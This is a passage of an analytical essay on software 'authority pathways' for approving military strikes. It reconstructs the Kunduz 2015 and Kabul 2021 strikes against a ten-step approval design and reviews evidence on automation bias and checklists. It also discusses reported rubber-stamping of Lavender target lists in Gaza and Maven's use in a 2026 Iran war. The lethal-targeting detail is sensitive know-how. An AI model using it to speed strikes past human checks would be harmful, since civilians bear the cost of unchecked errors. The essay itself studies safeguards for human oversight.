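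A language model can apply the rules from an order written in plain English, whereas Arkin's group had to translate each rule into a logical expression. Using a language model saves work but removes the expression that a lawyer could inspect. With the cultural property rule, a reader can see that the programmer wrote "near" in place of the law's "attack". If a model made the same substitution, reviewers might discover it only by testing many cases.

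*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) sets out a benchmark for such tests, comparing language models on how well they follow the core legal rules on targeting and how much civilian harm they allow. Separating the two measures is useful because a model might never select a hospital as a target yet choose strikes on lawful targets that would kill far too many civilians. But a good score would show only that the model had chosen acceptably in the benchmark's scenarios. It wouldn't identify a stable rule behind those choices, or show that the facts given to the model in a real operation were true.

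*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) returns to explicit rules. It proposes turning rules of engagement, targeting directives and mission plans into legal clauses that software executes after a legal officer has reviewed them. For some kinds of engagement, the system could use force only if a separate interlock for each designated officer allowed it, so that one compromised component couldn't authorise an attack on its own.

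This resembles the APWE's separate approvals, but the proposal says that the commander's judgment would apply "at the speed of the system". That suggests the officers would often set their conditions in advance rather than look at each target, which would raise the same problem as Arkin's pre-mission authorisation. The proposal uses a fictional search and rescue drone as its example and leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

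## Kunduz 2015 and Kabul 2021: what a step check would have caught

Across two mistaken American strikes in Afghanistan, people skipped some required steps and completed others with false information. On 3 October 2015, a gunship destroyed the main building of a hospital in Kunduz run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), an international medical charity. On 29 August 2021, a drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

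There is no evidence that either crew used an authority pathway, so comparing the strikes with the ten steps of the Canadian design is retrospective. The comparison assumes the people involved would have behaved much as they did, although a different screen might have changed what they asked and when.

### How a gunship came to fire on a hospital

The US military had the hospital's location long before the strike. According to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016), the hospital had been on the American no-strike list since 28 October 2014. After the Taliban seized Kunduz on 28 September 2015, MSF sent the hospital's coordinates to several American and Afghan headquarters. At least 35 people received them by email before the strike.

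American special forces and Afghan troops fought their way back into the city and held the police headquarters. They had expected to stay for a day but were still there on the third night, after repeated attacks. When the aircraft supporting them ran out of ammunition on 2 October, commanders launched an AC-130U gunship 69 minutes early. The AC-130U is a large aircraft that circles its target and fires from the side.

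The crew missed its briefing and took off without a map of protected sites. The aircraft's computers lacked no-strike data for Kunduz. At 18:47 an officer at headquarters emailed the crew a file with the hospital's location, but it never arrived, and the aircraft's data link failed at 21:09. Nobody at headquarters checked that the crew had the file or radioed the information to them.

Over Kunduz, the gunship's crew moved farther out to avoid a ground threat, which made its sensors less accurate. The ground force commander, through his joint terminal attack controller, then passed on coordinates for a compound belonging to Afghanistan's intelligence service. He believed the Taliban held it, and Afghan forces planned to clear it that night. The gunship's camera pointed at an open field more than 300 metres from the compound. The crew searched nearby for a more likely target and settled on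 a large complex, which was the hospital.

The navigator told the controller about the mismatch and asked whether the large complex was the right one. About 15 seconds later the controller said it was. Neither he nor the commander could see the complex, and they were relying on their Afghan partners, but they didn't tell the crew this. When the navigator reported nine men in the compound, the controller replied that the Taliban controlled it and that the nine were hostile.

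One member of the crew came close to preventing the strike. After the gunship moved directly over the city, the operator of its television camera re-entered the coordinates, and this time the camera pointed at the intelligence compound. He told his colleagues that he wanted to be completely sure before they declared anybody hostile. But the navigator told the controller only that the coordinates had led to a field and asked for a better description.

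The controller described a walled compound with several buildings and an arched gate on the north side. The hospital had a covered gate on its north side, while the crew could see a vehicle gate only on the south side of the intelligence compound. One crew member later wrote that they knew "with 100% certainty" that they had found the objective.

At about 02:02 the commander asked the crew to attack. He later said he had believed enemy fire had pinned down the Afghan convoy near its objective. The crew had the convoy on camera about nine kilometres away, and nobody was attacking it. When the crew asked which rules of engagement applied, the controller cited self-defence. But he had earlier asked the crew to "soften the target", and an attack to prepare the way for an assault needed approval from the top commander in Afghanistan.

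At 02:07 the crew radioed the target's coordinates to headquarters, which didn't acknowledge them. The crew opened fire at 02:08 and fired 211 rounds in 30 minutes.

MSF staff began alerting American officials at 02:19. Headquarters asked the crew whether its fire was affecting the trauma centre, which the officers on duty thought was a separate site south of the target. The crew answered that all its fire was landing in and around a T-shaped building, unaware that this was the trauma centre. The investigators state in their findings that headquarters realised the crew was firing on the trauma centre at 02:25, but in their narrative an officer announces it at 02:33. The attack ended at about 02:38.

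The investigators counted at least 30 dead and 37 wounded. MSF later put the death toll at 42, including 14 of its staff. U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* acknowledges the higher figure but says nobody has verified it independently.

MSF and the American investigators also differ on intent. MSF's *Reveals the view from inside the hospital before, during & after airstrikes* (2015) says there were no armed combatants or fighting on the hospital's grounds, and that the attack seemed purposeful to those inside. The investigators agreed that nobody was fighting from the hospital, which was treating wounded Taliban as well as civilians. But they concluded that neither the aircrew nor the ground force knew the building was a hospital. The commander of US forces found that some personnel had failed to comply with the law of armed conflict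 and the rules of engagement. He didn't call this a war crime, a term that U.S. Central Command says is typically reserved for intentional acts. The investigation named 16 service members for possible action, and the penalties were administrative, such as reprimands and removal from command.

### Kunduz against the ten steps

The right-hand column of this table is analysis. Each notification to the tasking authority counts there as part of the request that goes with it.

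| Step | What happened | What a pathway might have done |
|---|---|---|
| Positive identification (PID) checklist | The crew matched the hospital to a spoken description of another compound | Accepted the match, unless the software also compared coordinates |
| Request to use force | The ground commander approved the attack as self-defence | Blocked it if the software required the top commander's approval; accepted it under a self-defence template |
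| Collateral damage estimate (CDE) | Nobody considered that civilians might be in the compound | Held the weapon until somebody entered an estimate, even a wrong one |
| Weapon plan | The crew chose ammunition for destroying a building, although the controller had asked for a mix suited to people | Shown the difference to whoever approved the plan |
| Request to release the weapon | The controller cleared the crew to fire, and headquarters did not acknowledge the coordinates | Held the weapon until headquarters replied, if the design required that and the link worked |
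| Laser on target | The investigators describe no such step | Treated the step as unnecessary |
| Weapon release | The crew fired for 30 minutes | Stopped later rounds if somebody withdrew permission |
| Continuous eyes on target | The crew watched the hospital for most of 68 minutes | Shown the step as complete |

A pathway would have had a good chance of stopping the attack because the required authority was missing. If the software had required the top commander's approval, his staff would have had to ask what the target was. The special operations headquarters thought the Afghan forces were going to a prison in the south of the city and had a drone watching it. The ground commander intended to hit the intelligence compound, but the gunship was aiming at the hospital. A shared screen showing the target's position could have exposed these differences before anyone fired.

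But the ground commander called the attack self-defence. The Canadian designers planned a separate template for troops under fire, and a crew using it might have needed only his approval. His approval would then have completed the step, even though it rested on a false belief about the convoy. A stricter template could require the crew to state where the threatened troops are and who is attacking them. The crew had the convoy on camera nine kilometres away, so they could not honestly have given an answer that justified firing.

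The ten steps don't include a separate search of the no-strike list, but designers could add one to the PID checklist or the damage estimate. The result would depend on which coordinates the software searched. The commander's coordinates were for the intelligence compound, about 400 metres from the hospital. A search there might have found no protected site, and the crew could then have fired on the hospital with the check marked complete.

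The software would therefore need to use the position in the gunship's fire-control system, which a crew member had changed to that of the large complex. A search at that position should have found the hospital. The software could also have compared that position with the commander's coordinates and locked the guns because the two were hundreds of metres apart. This comparison is probably the simplest interlock that would have stopped the attack, since nobody has to judge who is inside a building.

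The crew had no map because the aircraft's data link had failed, and an authority pathway could have failed for the same reason. Without the link, it couldn't have downloaded the no-strike list or sent a request to headquarters. A strict interlock would have kept the guns locked and saved the hospital, but the crew would also have been unable to defend the troops at the police headquarters if the Taliban had attacked again. If the interlock had included an override for failed communications, the crew would probably have used it, because they believed they had the right target and permission to fire.

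A stored list would have been better than an override. The hospital had been in the database for 11 months, so technicians could have loaded it before any flight that week. The software would also need to show "no list loaded" differently from "no protected site found". If both produced a green block, users could not have told from the display that the list was missing.

The mistaken identification would have been the hardest error for software to catch, because the crew repeatedly asked for confirmation. They asked whether they had the right complex, which side the gate was on, which rules applied and whether to strike the T-shaped building. The controller answered each question. If a checklist had included "Has the ground commander confirmed the target?", the truthful answer would have been yes.

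A review later that morning suggests how such a record might have looked. An officer and his legal adviser watched the gunship's recording and, according to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan, believed the strike was procedurally correct. They thought the crew had confirmed the target and obtained the commander's intent and authorisation. The later investigators disagreed because they compared those confirmations with what the crew could see and where the convoy was.

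A pathway might also have shortened the attack. An interlock cannot stop a missile once the crew fires it, but a gunship needs permission for every round. If headquarters had seen the gunship's aim point on the same map as the hospital, MSF's first call could have led to a stop order in much less than the 19 minutes it took. But with the data link down, someone would still have had to match the aim point to the hospital by radio, as happened that night.

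### How an aid worker's car became a target

On 26 August 2021, a suicide bomber at Kabul airport killed 13 American service members and roughly 170 Afghan civilians, according to the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours*. American forces were still evacuating people and expected another attack. *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023) reports that officials had intelligence that the next attack would involve a white Toyota Corolla. On 29 August, analysts watched a white Corolla stop at what they believed was an Islamic State compound, and they tracked it.

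The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker. Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes* says that a strike cell based in Qatar wrongly identified him as a potential threat and followed him around the city. The Intercept (2021) reports that the surveillance lasted eight hours and describes the evidence behind such strikes as often "razor thin".

CBS News reports that the military intended to kill an Islamic State terrorist who was threatening the airport. Whoever approved the strike was therefore deciding whether to kill a bomber. That decision may have been reasonable given the threat the strike cell described, but the man under surveillance in the car was someone else.

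Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, reviewed the strike. He interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of them directly involved, according to his fact sheet, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021). His full report is classified, so outsiders can't trace each approval as closely as they can for Kunduz. He found no violation of the law of war and attributed the deaths to "execution errors" combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek evidence for an existing belief and to read unclear evidence as supporting it.

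Kaufman and Liebermann, in *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians*, report Said's finding that there were signs of children at the site two minutes before the crew fired. In Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*, Said explains that he reviewed the data over weeks, whereas the strike team had to decide "in a matter of hours".

Analysts reported within minutes that the strike might have killed civilians, and within three hours they assessed that at least three children were dead, according to a *New York Times* account of Central Command investigation documents quoted by Common Dreams. Military officials meanwhile claimed there were "no indications" of harm to noncombatants. The Pentagon admitted its mistake in September.

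The Center for Civilians in Conflict lists the ten dead as Ahmadi, his sons Zamir, Faisal and Farzad, his cousin Naser, and five other children, the youngest aged two.

### Could every step have shown green?

In Kabul, every step could plausibly have been marked complete even though the strike was a mistake. The following reconstruction is hypothetical because the public record doesn't show how the strike cell documented each decision.

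The team completes a PID checklist, noting that the car matches the intelligence, that the driver stopped at a suspect compound and that analysts have watched him for hours. The tasking authority approves the use of force against a suspected bomber. Nobody has noticed a child, so the damage estimate shows no expected civilian casualties. The team plans the strike, receives permission to release the weapon and keeps the car in view. Every term in the release condition is true, although the identification and the damage estimate are wrong.

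The strike cell seems to have followed the car it meant to follow, and continuous observation of the target would not have corrected the error. Eight hours of video can show that the car outside a house is the same one that stopped at the compound, but not that the compound belonged to Islamic State or that the driver was a member.

A match with the intelligence may also have seemed stronger than it was. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a city has 1,000 white Corollas and one belongs to a bomber. A car that fits that description has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the bomber's. A stop at a suspect compound raises that chance, but how much depends on how reliable the information about the compound is and how many innocent drivers stop there. A checklist that gives each match a tick doesn't show how much each one raises the chance.

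A pathway could still have helped with the communication breakdowns. If one analyst had doubts about the compound, a shared screen could have shown those doubts to the rest of the team and to the tasking authority. The software could also have required a new damage estimate when the car stopped near a house, and a final check for civilians before release. If that check had revealed the child, an interlock could have blocked the missile's release. But someone would have had to recognise the child in the video, which the team failed to do.

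Said called the strike "very unique", given the high threat and the short time available, and advised against drawing wider conclusions from it. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* disagrees, arguing that his own account raises profound questions about the methods behind the American drone programme. One strike can't show how often such errors occur.

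### Three checks that share one error

Several completed checks are reassuring if each could have caught the others' mistakes. The percentages in the following illustration are invented and are not estimates for Kunduz or Kabul.

Suppose the first identification is wrong 10% of the time. Three people then check it, and each catches half the errors that reach them. If they work independently, the share of identifications that are wrong and still get through is:

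**0.10 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0125, or 1.25%**

Now suppose the lawyer, the damage analyst and the tasking authority all rely on the same mistaken reading. Each does their own work properly but accepts that the car belongs to a bomber, so none of them catches the error. The screen looks exactly the same, but the 10% of identifications that are wrong all get through, eight times as many as before.

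Most teams probably fall somewhere in between. Let *s* be the share of wrong identifications for which all three checks rely on the original mistake. The share that gets through is then:

**0.10 × [*s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.125]**

If *s* is one half, about 5.6% get through. Adding a fourth check with the same weakness lowers this only to 5.3%, while keeping three checks and reducing *s* to one quarter lowers it to 3.4%. In this example, making the existing checks more independent helps much more than adding another.

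At Kunduz, several people appeared to confirm the target, but their confirmations depended on each other. The crew could see the hospital but didn't know what it was, and the controller and commander, who knew what they wanted to attack, couldn't see their intended target. When the crew asked about a T-shaped building, the controller and commander answered using a description from their Afghan partners. The crew treated the answer as if it came from somebody looking at the same building. The controller had added to this impression by referring to the place "that your sensor is on right now".

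The fresh coordinates were the exception because they came from the camera's position over the city and didn't depend on anyone's description of a gate. They contradicted the identification, but the navigator never passed them on.

### Steps that look for contrary evidence

Supporters of authority pathways can reply that these failures call for better steps. A checklist can include the question of what the crew would expect to see if it were wrong, and require a search for those signs. The software can then block the weapon from firing until somebody has answered.

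At Kunduz, there was plenty for this search to find. The building was well lit even though military aircraft were overhead, which the investigators thought should have raised questions. The crew saw nobody carrying a weapon. MSF had put two of its flags on the roof, although the hospital had no red cross or red crescent that the crew could readily see at night. The coordinates led to a different compound. The crew discussed some of these facts separately and then moved on, but a form with the question "What doesn't fit?" could have brought them all together.

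The software could also let any crew member mark the identification as disputed. At Kunduz, the camera operator's doubt reached only the navigator. In the Canadian design, the crew commander confirms each checklist before the tasking authority sees it, so a similar doubt might never reach that authority. If the software had kept the dispute visible until somebody answered it, the ground commander would have learned that his coordinates and the gunship's target didn't match.

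An independent reviewer would add further protection. The reviewer should see the original video and coordinates before hearing the team's conclusion, because someone who has been told "this is the bomber's car" already shares part of the error. In the earlier example where all three checks rely on the same mistake, one independent reviewer who catches half the errors would cut the share that gets through from 10% to 5%.

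Lack of time is a serious objection to a step check, but it applies unequally to the two strikes. The investigators found that the target in Kunduz wasn't urgent. The crew had recently refuelled and had time to confirm the target through several headquarters. In Kabul, a reviewer would have had hours to question the link between the car and Islamic State, but the signs of children that Said found appeared only about two minutes before launch. The review of the identification should therefore start early, with a separate search for civilians just before release.

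Reviewers can also wrongly object to correct identifications. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a force makes 1,000 identifications, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. A reviewer who stops half the wrong ones and objects to one in ten of the right ones would prevent 50 mistaken strikes and hold up 90 correct ones. Holding up a strike is usually worthwhile if it means looking again for five minutes, but many people could die if it lets a bomber reach a crowded airport gate. The force would need to know how often each kind of delay happens before it could set a sensible rule.

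The search for contrary evidence could become routine, like other written answers on a checklist, and a busy reviewer may begin to copy the team's conclusion instead of checking it independently. A force could test for this by inserting known errors in training and counting how many the reviewers catch.

### What the US military changed

Before the Kunduz strike, the American process for approving operations in Afghanistan didn't require a check of the no-strike list. By 28 October 2015, less than a month after the strike, two headquarters had changed the process to include one. General John Campbell, who commanded US forces there, approved further recommendations: a standard targeting procedure explaining how to use the list, backup plans for failed communications, and a review after every strike on a building. Most of these deal with missing information and skipped steps, which an authority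 pathway could help prevent.

CBS News reports that after the Kabul strike, Said recommended better sharing of information during strikes, a review of how teams check for civilians beforehand, and measures against confirmation bias. A record of completed steps can't reveal that bias.

In August 2022 the Defense Department adopted a wider programme, the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan. It called for "red teams" to challenge the assumptions behind a target, and for a centre of expertise on protecting civilians. In 2025 the department moved to close the centre and the Pentagon office responsible for the plan, although Congress had written the centre into law. So in 2026 it is unsafe to assume that an American strike team has an independent challenger just because the 2022 plan called for one.

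## Whether people still check: experiments and reports from Gaza

An authority pathway can require a person to confirm a step, but the step protects civilians only if that person looks at the evidence first. The evaluation of the Authority Pathway for Weapon Engagement (APWE) didn't test whether users did this. The closest evidence comes from airline cockpits, where researchers have compared checklists that pilots complete themselves with partly automated ones.

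### Checklists that complete themselves

Pilots can complete even conventional checklists without really checking. Berman and Dismukes (2010), in *Designing a Better Error Trap*, counted 194 deviations from checklist procedure on 60 flights at three airlines. In 48, the crew mishandled a "flow-and-check" procedure, in which pilots first set the switches from memory and then use the checklist to confirm them. The checklist should catch a switch they missed, but a pilot who has just worked through the panel may answer "set" out of habit.

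Boorman (2001) examined two decades of airline accidents for Boeing and argued in *Safety Benefits of Electronic Checklists* that electronic checklists reduce or eliminate several of the errors crews make with paper ones, such as skipping a line.

In *Electronic checklists*, NASA researchers Degani and Palmer (1991) looked for drawbacks to electronic checklists by comparing a paper checklist with two electronic ones in a flight simulator. Segal (1994), who later used their video recordings, describes the experiment in detail in *Effects of Checklist Interface on Non-verbal Crew Communications*. Twenty-four pilots from one American airline formed 12 crews, and four crews used each checklist. With the manual electronic version, a pilot touched each item on the screen, and the software then checked the aircraft's systems to see whether it had been done. With the automatic version, the software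 checked the items it could sense, about 70% of the list, and showed the completed ones in green before the pilot touched anything.

On the last leg, birds struck the aircraft just after take-off. A fire warning lit up for nine seconds and went out. Both engines lost power, but the right one lost much more, so a crew that shut down the left engine was relying on the weaker one.

| Checklist | Who marks an item complete | Crews that shut down the wrong engine | Observer's rating of procedures and handling, out of 5 |
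|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | The pilots | 1 of 4 | 3.7 |
| Manual electronic | A pilot, with the software checking | 2 of 4 | 3.6 |
| Automatic electronic | Mostly the software | 3 of 4 | 4.2 |

All 12 crews landed safely, and one of the automatic crews restarted the engine immediately. Mosier, Palmer and Degani warned in *Electronic Checklists* (1992), a follow-up on crew decisions, that such checklists may solve some problems and create others. According to Segal, Mosier found that crews discussed fewer pieces of information as the checklist became more automatic. This fits the idea that crews look around less when software does more of the checking.

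There were too few crews to establish this, though. If four of the eight crews with paper or automatic checklists would have shut down the wrong engine with either kind, random assignment would still have put at least three of those four in the automatic group about 24% of the time.

The last column of the table shows why expert ratings of such software call for caution. An experienced pilot in the cockpit gave the automatic crews the best marks, including for communication and workload management. Two other experts rated the videos and found no consistent difference. The automatic crews may have worked more smoothly, as the observer thought, but three of the four still chose the wrong engine. The same caution applies to the experts' praise for the APWE in 2018.

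### Following instructions that the gauges contradict

Larger experiments give clearer results. *Automation*, a report to NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka, describes an experiment in which she and her colleagues gave 80 students a simple flight task. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They also had to press a button at each of 100 events, when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. The researchers told them that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and the map never were.

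The aid failed to announce six events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of them, while students without it missed 0.18. The APWE's designers had warned of this kind of error.

On six other occasions, the aid gave a wrong instruction, and the students followed it 3.92 times on average, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Almost a quarter of them followed all six, and only one student followed none. They did this even though they underestimated the aid, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%.

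The students with the aid did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 against 83.7 for those without it. The aid helped more on ordinary events than it hurt on difficult ones, so an airline could reasonably want it, although Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the results as a reason for alarm about cockpit design.

This is a problem for a weapons crew because the human errors now fall where the machine fails. In the experiment, the aid and the person together missed 2.44 events in 100. A designer might have expected them to miss about 0.18, because the aid alone misses six in 100 and an unaided person misses 3% of those. The actual figure was nearly 14 times as high.

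In a second experiment, with 144 students working alone or in pairs, Skitka's group tried several remedies. None of the following made a significant difference to either kind of error:

- a second person who shared responsibility for monitoring;
- the word "Verify" beside every instruction;
- training in which the students learned that they *must* verify each instruction.

Authority pathways rely on similar measures. The second student also had multiplication problems to do, which may have weakened the effect, but officers who approve strikes have other work too. Teaching students about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them did help. Those students followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. The teaching did not help with events that the aid failed to announce.

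Students have little at stake in a laboratory, and professionals might take more care if they had to answer for their decisions. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested this with airline pilots who were used to automated cockpits, and found that making them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who reported feeling accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors, but the researchers found this afterwards, and careful people may simply be more likely to feel accountable. In a pathway, requiring pilots to confirm each checklist under their own name makes them accountable but doesn't necessarily make them feel that way.

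### Cadets and civilians

Military training might make people more careful with advice from software. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age who had been to university. The civilians came from a 2022 survey of about 9,000 adults in nine countries, which two of the three researchers had run.

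Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and some recommendations were wrong.

Cadets changed their answers less often than civilians. The rates are 6.5% and 11.6% in the paper's text but 14% and 23% in its tables. In both versions, the cadets' rate is roughly three-fifths of the civilians'. The cadets also paid more attention to whether the adviser had been tested. They changed 8.5% of their answers after advice from a well-tested adviser and 4.6% after advice from an untested one, whereas the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation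 bias. They think military education may be the reason but don't claim to have proved it.

A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that the civilians may have changed their answers more often because they were worse at recognising aircraft. In the practice rounds, they got 52% right and the cadets 77%. With only two possible answers, 52% is barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The cadets also took the test three years later, after AI tools had become much more familiar.

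The 2022 survey is a reason to be careful with short training courses. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had an estimated 20% chance of changing an answer on an AI system's advice. The chance was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. The survey compared different people and didn't follow anyone through a course, but the results suggest that a little knowledge could make reliance worse before more knowledge improves it.

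The experiment also made independent judgment easier than a pathway does, because every participant answered before seeing the recommendation. A tasking authority who opens a completed checklist sees the crew's conclusion first, and may never form a separate opinion to compare it with.

### Surgery: the same checklist, two results

Hospitals have tested mandatory steps on a much larger scale and measured the effect on deaths. The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist requires the team to pause before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room, to confirm details such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation.

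Haynes and colleagues (2009) studied the introduction of a surgical checklist in eight hospitals around the world, comparing nearly 4,000 patients before it with nearly 4,000 after. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the rate of major complications fell from 11% to 7%. Ontario then required its hospitals to use surgical checklists. Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals there in the three months before and after each hospital adopted one. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance.

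Lucian Leape, a surgeon who wrote a commentary on the Ontario study, thought that staff had probably filled in the checklist without doing what it required. The hospitals reported almost universal use, but that figure came from the same people who ticked the boxes. The eight hospitals in the first study had also worked to introduce the checklist and train their teams, which a government order can't guarantee.

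The first study may instead have overstated the benefit. It had no control group, so other improvements at the same time could account for some of the fall, and staff may have worked more carefully because researchers were watching. Ontario also had less room to improve, because its death rate before the checklist was already lower than the eight hospitals' rate with it.

Both readings are probably partly right. The Ontario result makes it very unlikely that the checklist halved deaths, but it doesn't show that the checklist was useless, because the margin of error runs from a reduction of about a fifth in the odds of death to a slight increase. Ontario's completion figures still looked excellent. A military headquarters that judges its authority pathway by the share of steps completed would likewise get a figure near 100% whether or not anybody was checking.

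### Twenty seconds per target

The most serious allegation that people in war approve targets without properly checking them concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that produces potential human targets. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine*, citing interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that the army had largely treated Lavender's output as if it were a human decision early in the war in Gaza. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day, and added nothing except a stamp of approval. According to the report, the main check was whether the person was a man, and the army used Lavender this way even though its own sampling had found that about one in ten of the system's identifications was wrong.

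The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied this. They said that they don't use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether somebody is one. They described the system in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently check that each target meets the requirements of international law and the IDF's own orders.

Kahn and colleagues also doubt the claim that officers approved targets in 20 seconds. In a footnote that relies on later newspaper reporting, they call it "likely incorrect" and say that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders would accept. But both accounts could be true, because an officer can approve a target in 20 seconds under a policy that accepts low confidence.

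Nobody outside the IDF can settle the matter from public evidence. The officers are anonymous, and their accounts don't establish how many units worked this way or for how long. It is also unclear what other examination a target received before or after the 20 seconds. If another analyst had spent an hour on the file, a short final approval would be less alarming. The IDF's description of its rules doesn't settle the matter either, because requiring an independent examination doesn't show that officers carried one out. Logs of the time spent on each target and the share that officers rejected would be far better evidence, but the IDF has not published any.

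If the officer's account is accurate, the check was nearly worthless however long it took, because even if done perfectly it would miss most of the system's errors. Confirming that the target is a man would catch a woman listed by mistake, but it would pass every male teacher or police officer whom the system had mistaken for a fighter.

Lack of time doesn't fully explain the short reviews either. Sixty targets at 20 seconds each take 20 minutes, so an officer with dozens of targets a day could have spent several minutes on each, unless other duties filled his shift. If they didn't, the short reviews would have come from what his superiors expected of him, and better software alone wouldn't have changed that.

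### Maven in the Iran war

The United States uses the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, to combine sensor data and help identify targets. Kahn and colleagues write that, before 2026, about 20 people in a US Army corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used it to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, which helped American forces attack thousands of targets in a short period.

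These figures give the speed of the whole process, but not how long a person examined each target, how many proposals commanders refused, or whether the reviewers had any information that didn't come through Maven. If the time saved came entirely from moving data faster, commanders could have had as long as before to think, or longer. But some of it may have come from shorter reviews. Replacing staff with software lost little if most of the 2,000 people in Iraq were copying information between systems, but if some of them were checking each other's work, the smaller team has fewer chances to notice a mistake.

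The Iran war therefore does not prove that American officers rubber-stamped targets, though the presence of a commander in the process does not rule it out.

### How much time each request gets

The time available for each request is easy to calculate:

**Time per request = number of reviewers × length of shift ÷ number of requests**

| Requests in an eight-hour shift | One reviewer | Four reviewers who divide the requests |
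|---|---|---|
| 60 | 8 minutes | 32 minutes |
| 240 | 2 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 1,000 | about 29 seconds | just under 2 minutes |

These are upper limits, because they leave no time for meals, briefings or telephone calls. They also assume that requests arrive evenly. If 30 of the 60 come in within one hour, a single reviewer has two minutes for each. The APWE requires two approvals for each engagement, so 60 targets would mean 120 requests, with four minutes for each.

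A force can also calculate how many reviewers it needs from the time an adequate review takes. If a review takes 15 minutes, one person can do at most 32 in an eight-hour shift, so 1,000 requests per shift require 32 reviewers. A force that plans for 1,000 requests and assigns three reviewers has decided in advance that they will spend less than a minute and a half on each, on average, whatever its procedures require.

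People don't always check, even when they have enough time. The students in Skitka's experiment could see at a glance that the gauge contradicted the instruction, but most of them still followed the instruction more than half the time.

### What might make people look

Designers often propose that the reviewer enter evidence instead of pressing a button. The cockpit experiment gives little support for extra actions alone, since two of the four crews that had to touch every item still shut down the wrong engine. It probably matters more that the reviewer reaches a conclusion before seeing the machine's. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when they had to decide first, wait for the advice or ask to see it than when it appeared automatically with an explanation. Participants liked these designs less, so a force that chooses its software by user ratings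 could easily reject the better version. Research that Kahn and colleagues cite also indicates that the most effective designs encourage people to verify the output independently, and that some kinds of explanation can increase misplaced trust. In a pathway, the tasking authority could write down what the video shows before the software reveals the crew's identification.

Written evidence can be unreliable even when the writer is honest. The pilots in the study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. An officer who fills in the form after making up their mind could similarly describe a weapon that nobody saw. The software should therefore make the reviewer mark the exact video frame or the report that supports each entry, so that someone else can look at it.

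There is less direct evidence for **varied prompts**. In Skitka's experiment, putting the word "Verify" beside every instruction had no measurable effect, which shows that a fixed prompt can fail. People plausibly stop noticing a label that never changes, but the experiment didn't test whether changing prompts work better. The most promising kind would have the crew answer a question about the particular target, such as which building is closest to the aim point and what people use it for. Changing only the wording or the position of the button would confuse a crew in a hurry, who need a familiar screen, without requiring them to look at the target.

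A force could also insert **seeded test cases**, which are files with a known error, and record whether the reviewer finds it. Rare errors are probably easy to miss. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to search cluttered images for a particular kind of object. People missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. A reviewer who has approved 200 correct identifications in a row may also be more likely to miss an error. Seeding makes errors less rare, and airport security already does this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of luggage.

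Test cases also measure checking directly, which completion rates can't do. The force would need many of them, because a reviewer who catches 18 out of 20 errors scores 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. The errors must also resemble real ones. If every test has a wrong date, reviewers will learn to check the date. A false target must never reach a weapon, so either the software would have to block release automatically for each test file, or the force would have to run the tests on a separate training system. Reviewers who suspect a test must still treat the file as real, or they might dismiss a genuine warning as an exercise.

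The software could **limit request rates** by not sending new requests to a reviewer who already has as many as they can examine properly. The experiments offer only indirect support for this. In the 2022 survey, participants changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which gave them less time but also hid more of the aircraft, so time pressure may not have been the cause. Even with a limit, an officer could approve a request in ten seconds and wait for the next one. The main value of a limit may be that it forces commanders to choose openly between fewer strikes and more reviewers. It would need an exception for troops in danger, and somebody outside the unit should count how often people use that exception.

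Training is usually cheaper than any of these. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines failures in cars, airliners and air defence, and recommends training alongside better design and processes. Skitka's second experiment supports teaching people about the specific errors they are likely to make. But Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that organisations favour training and new procedures partly because they misread the problem as over-reliance, when several mechanisms can lead people to overlook problems that an alerting system fails to flag.

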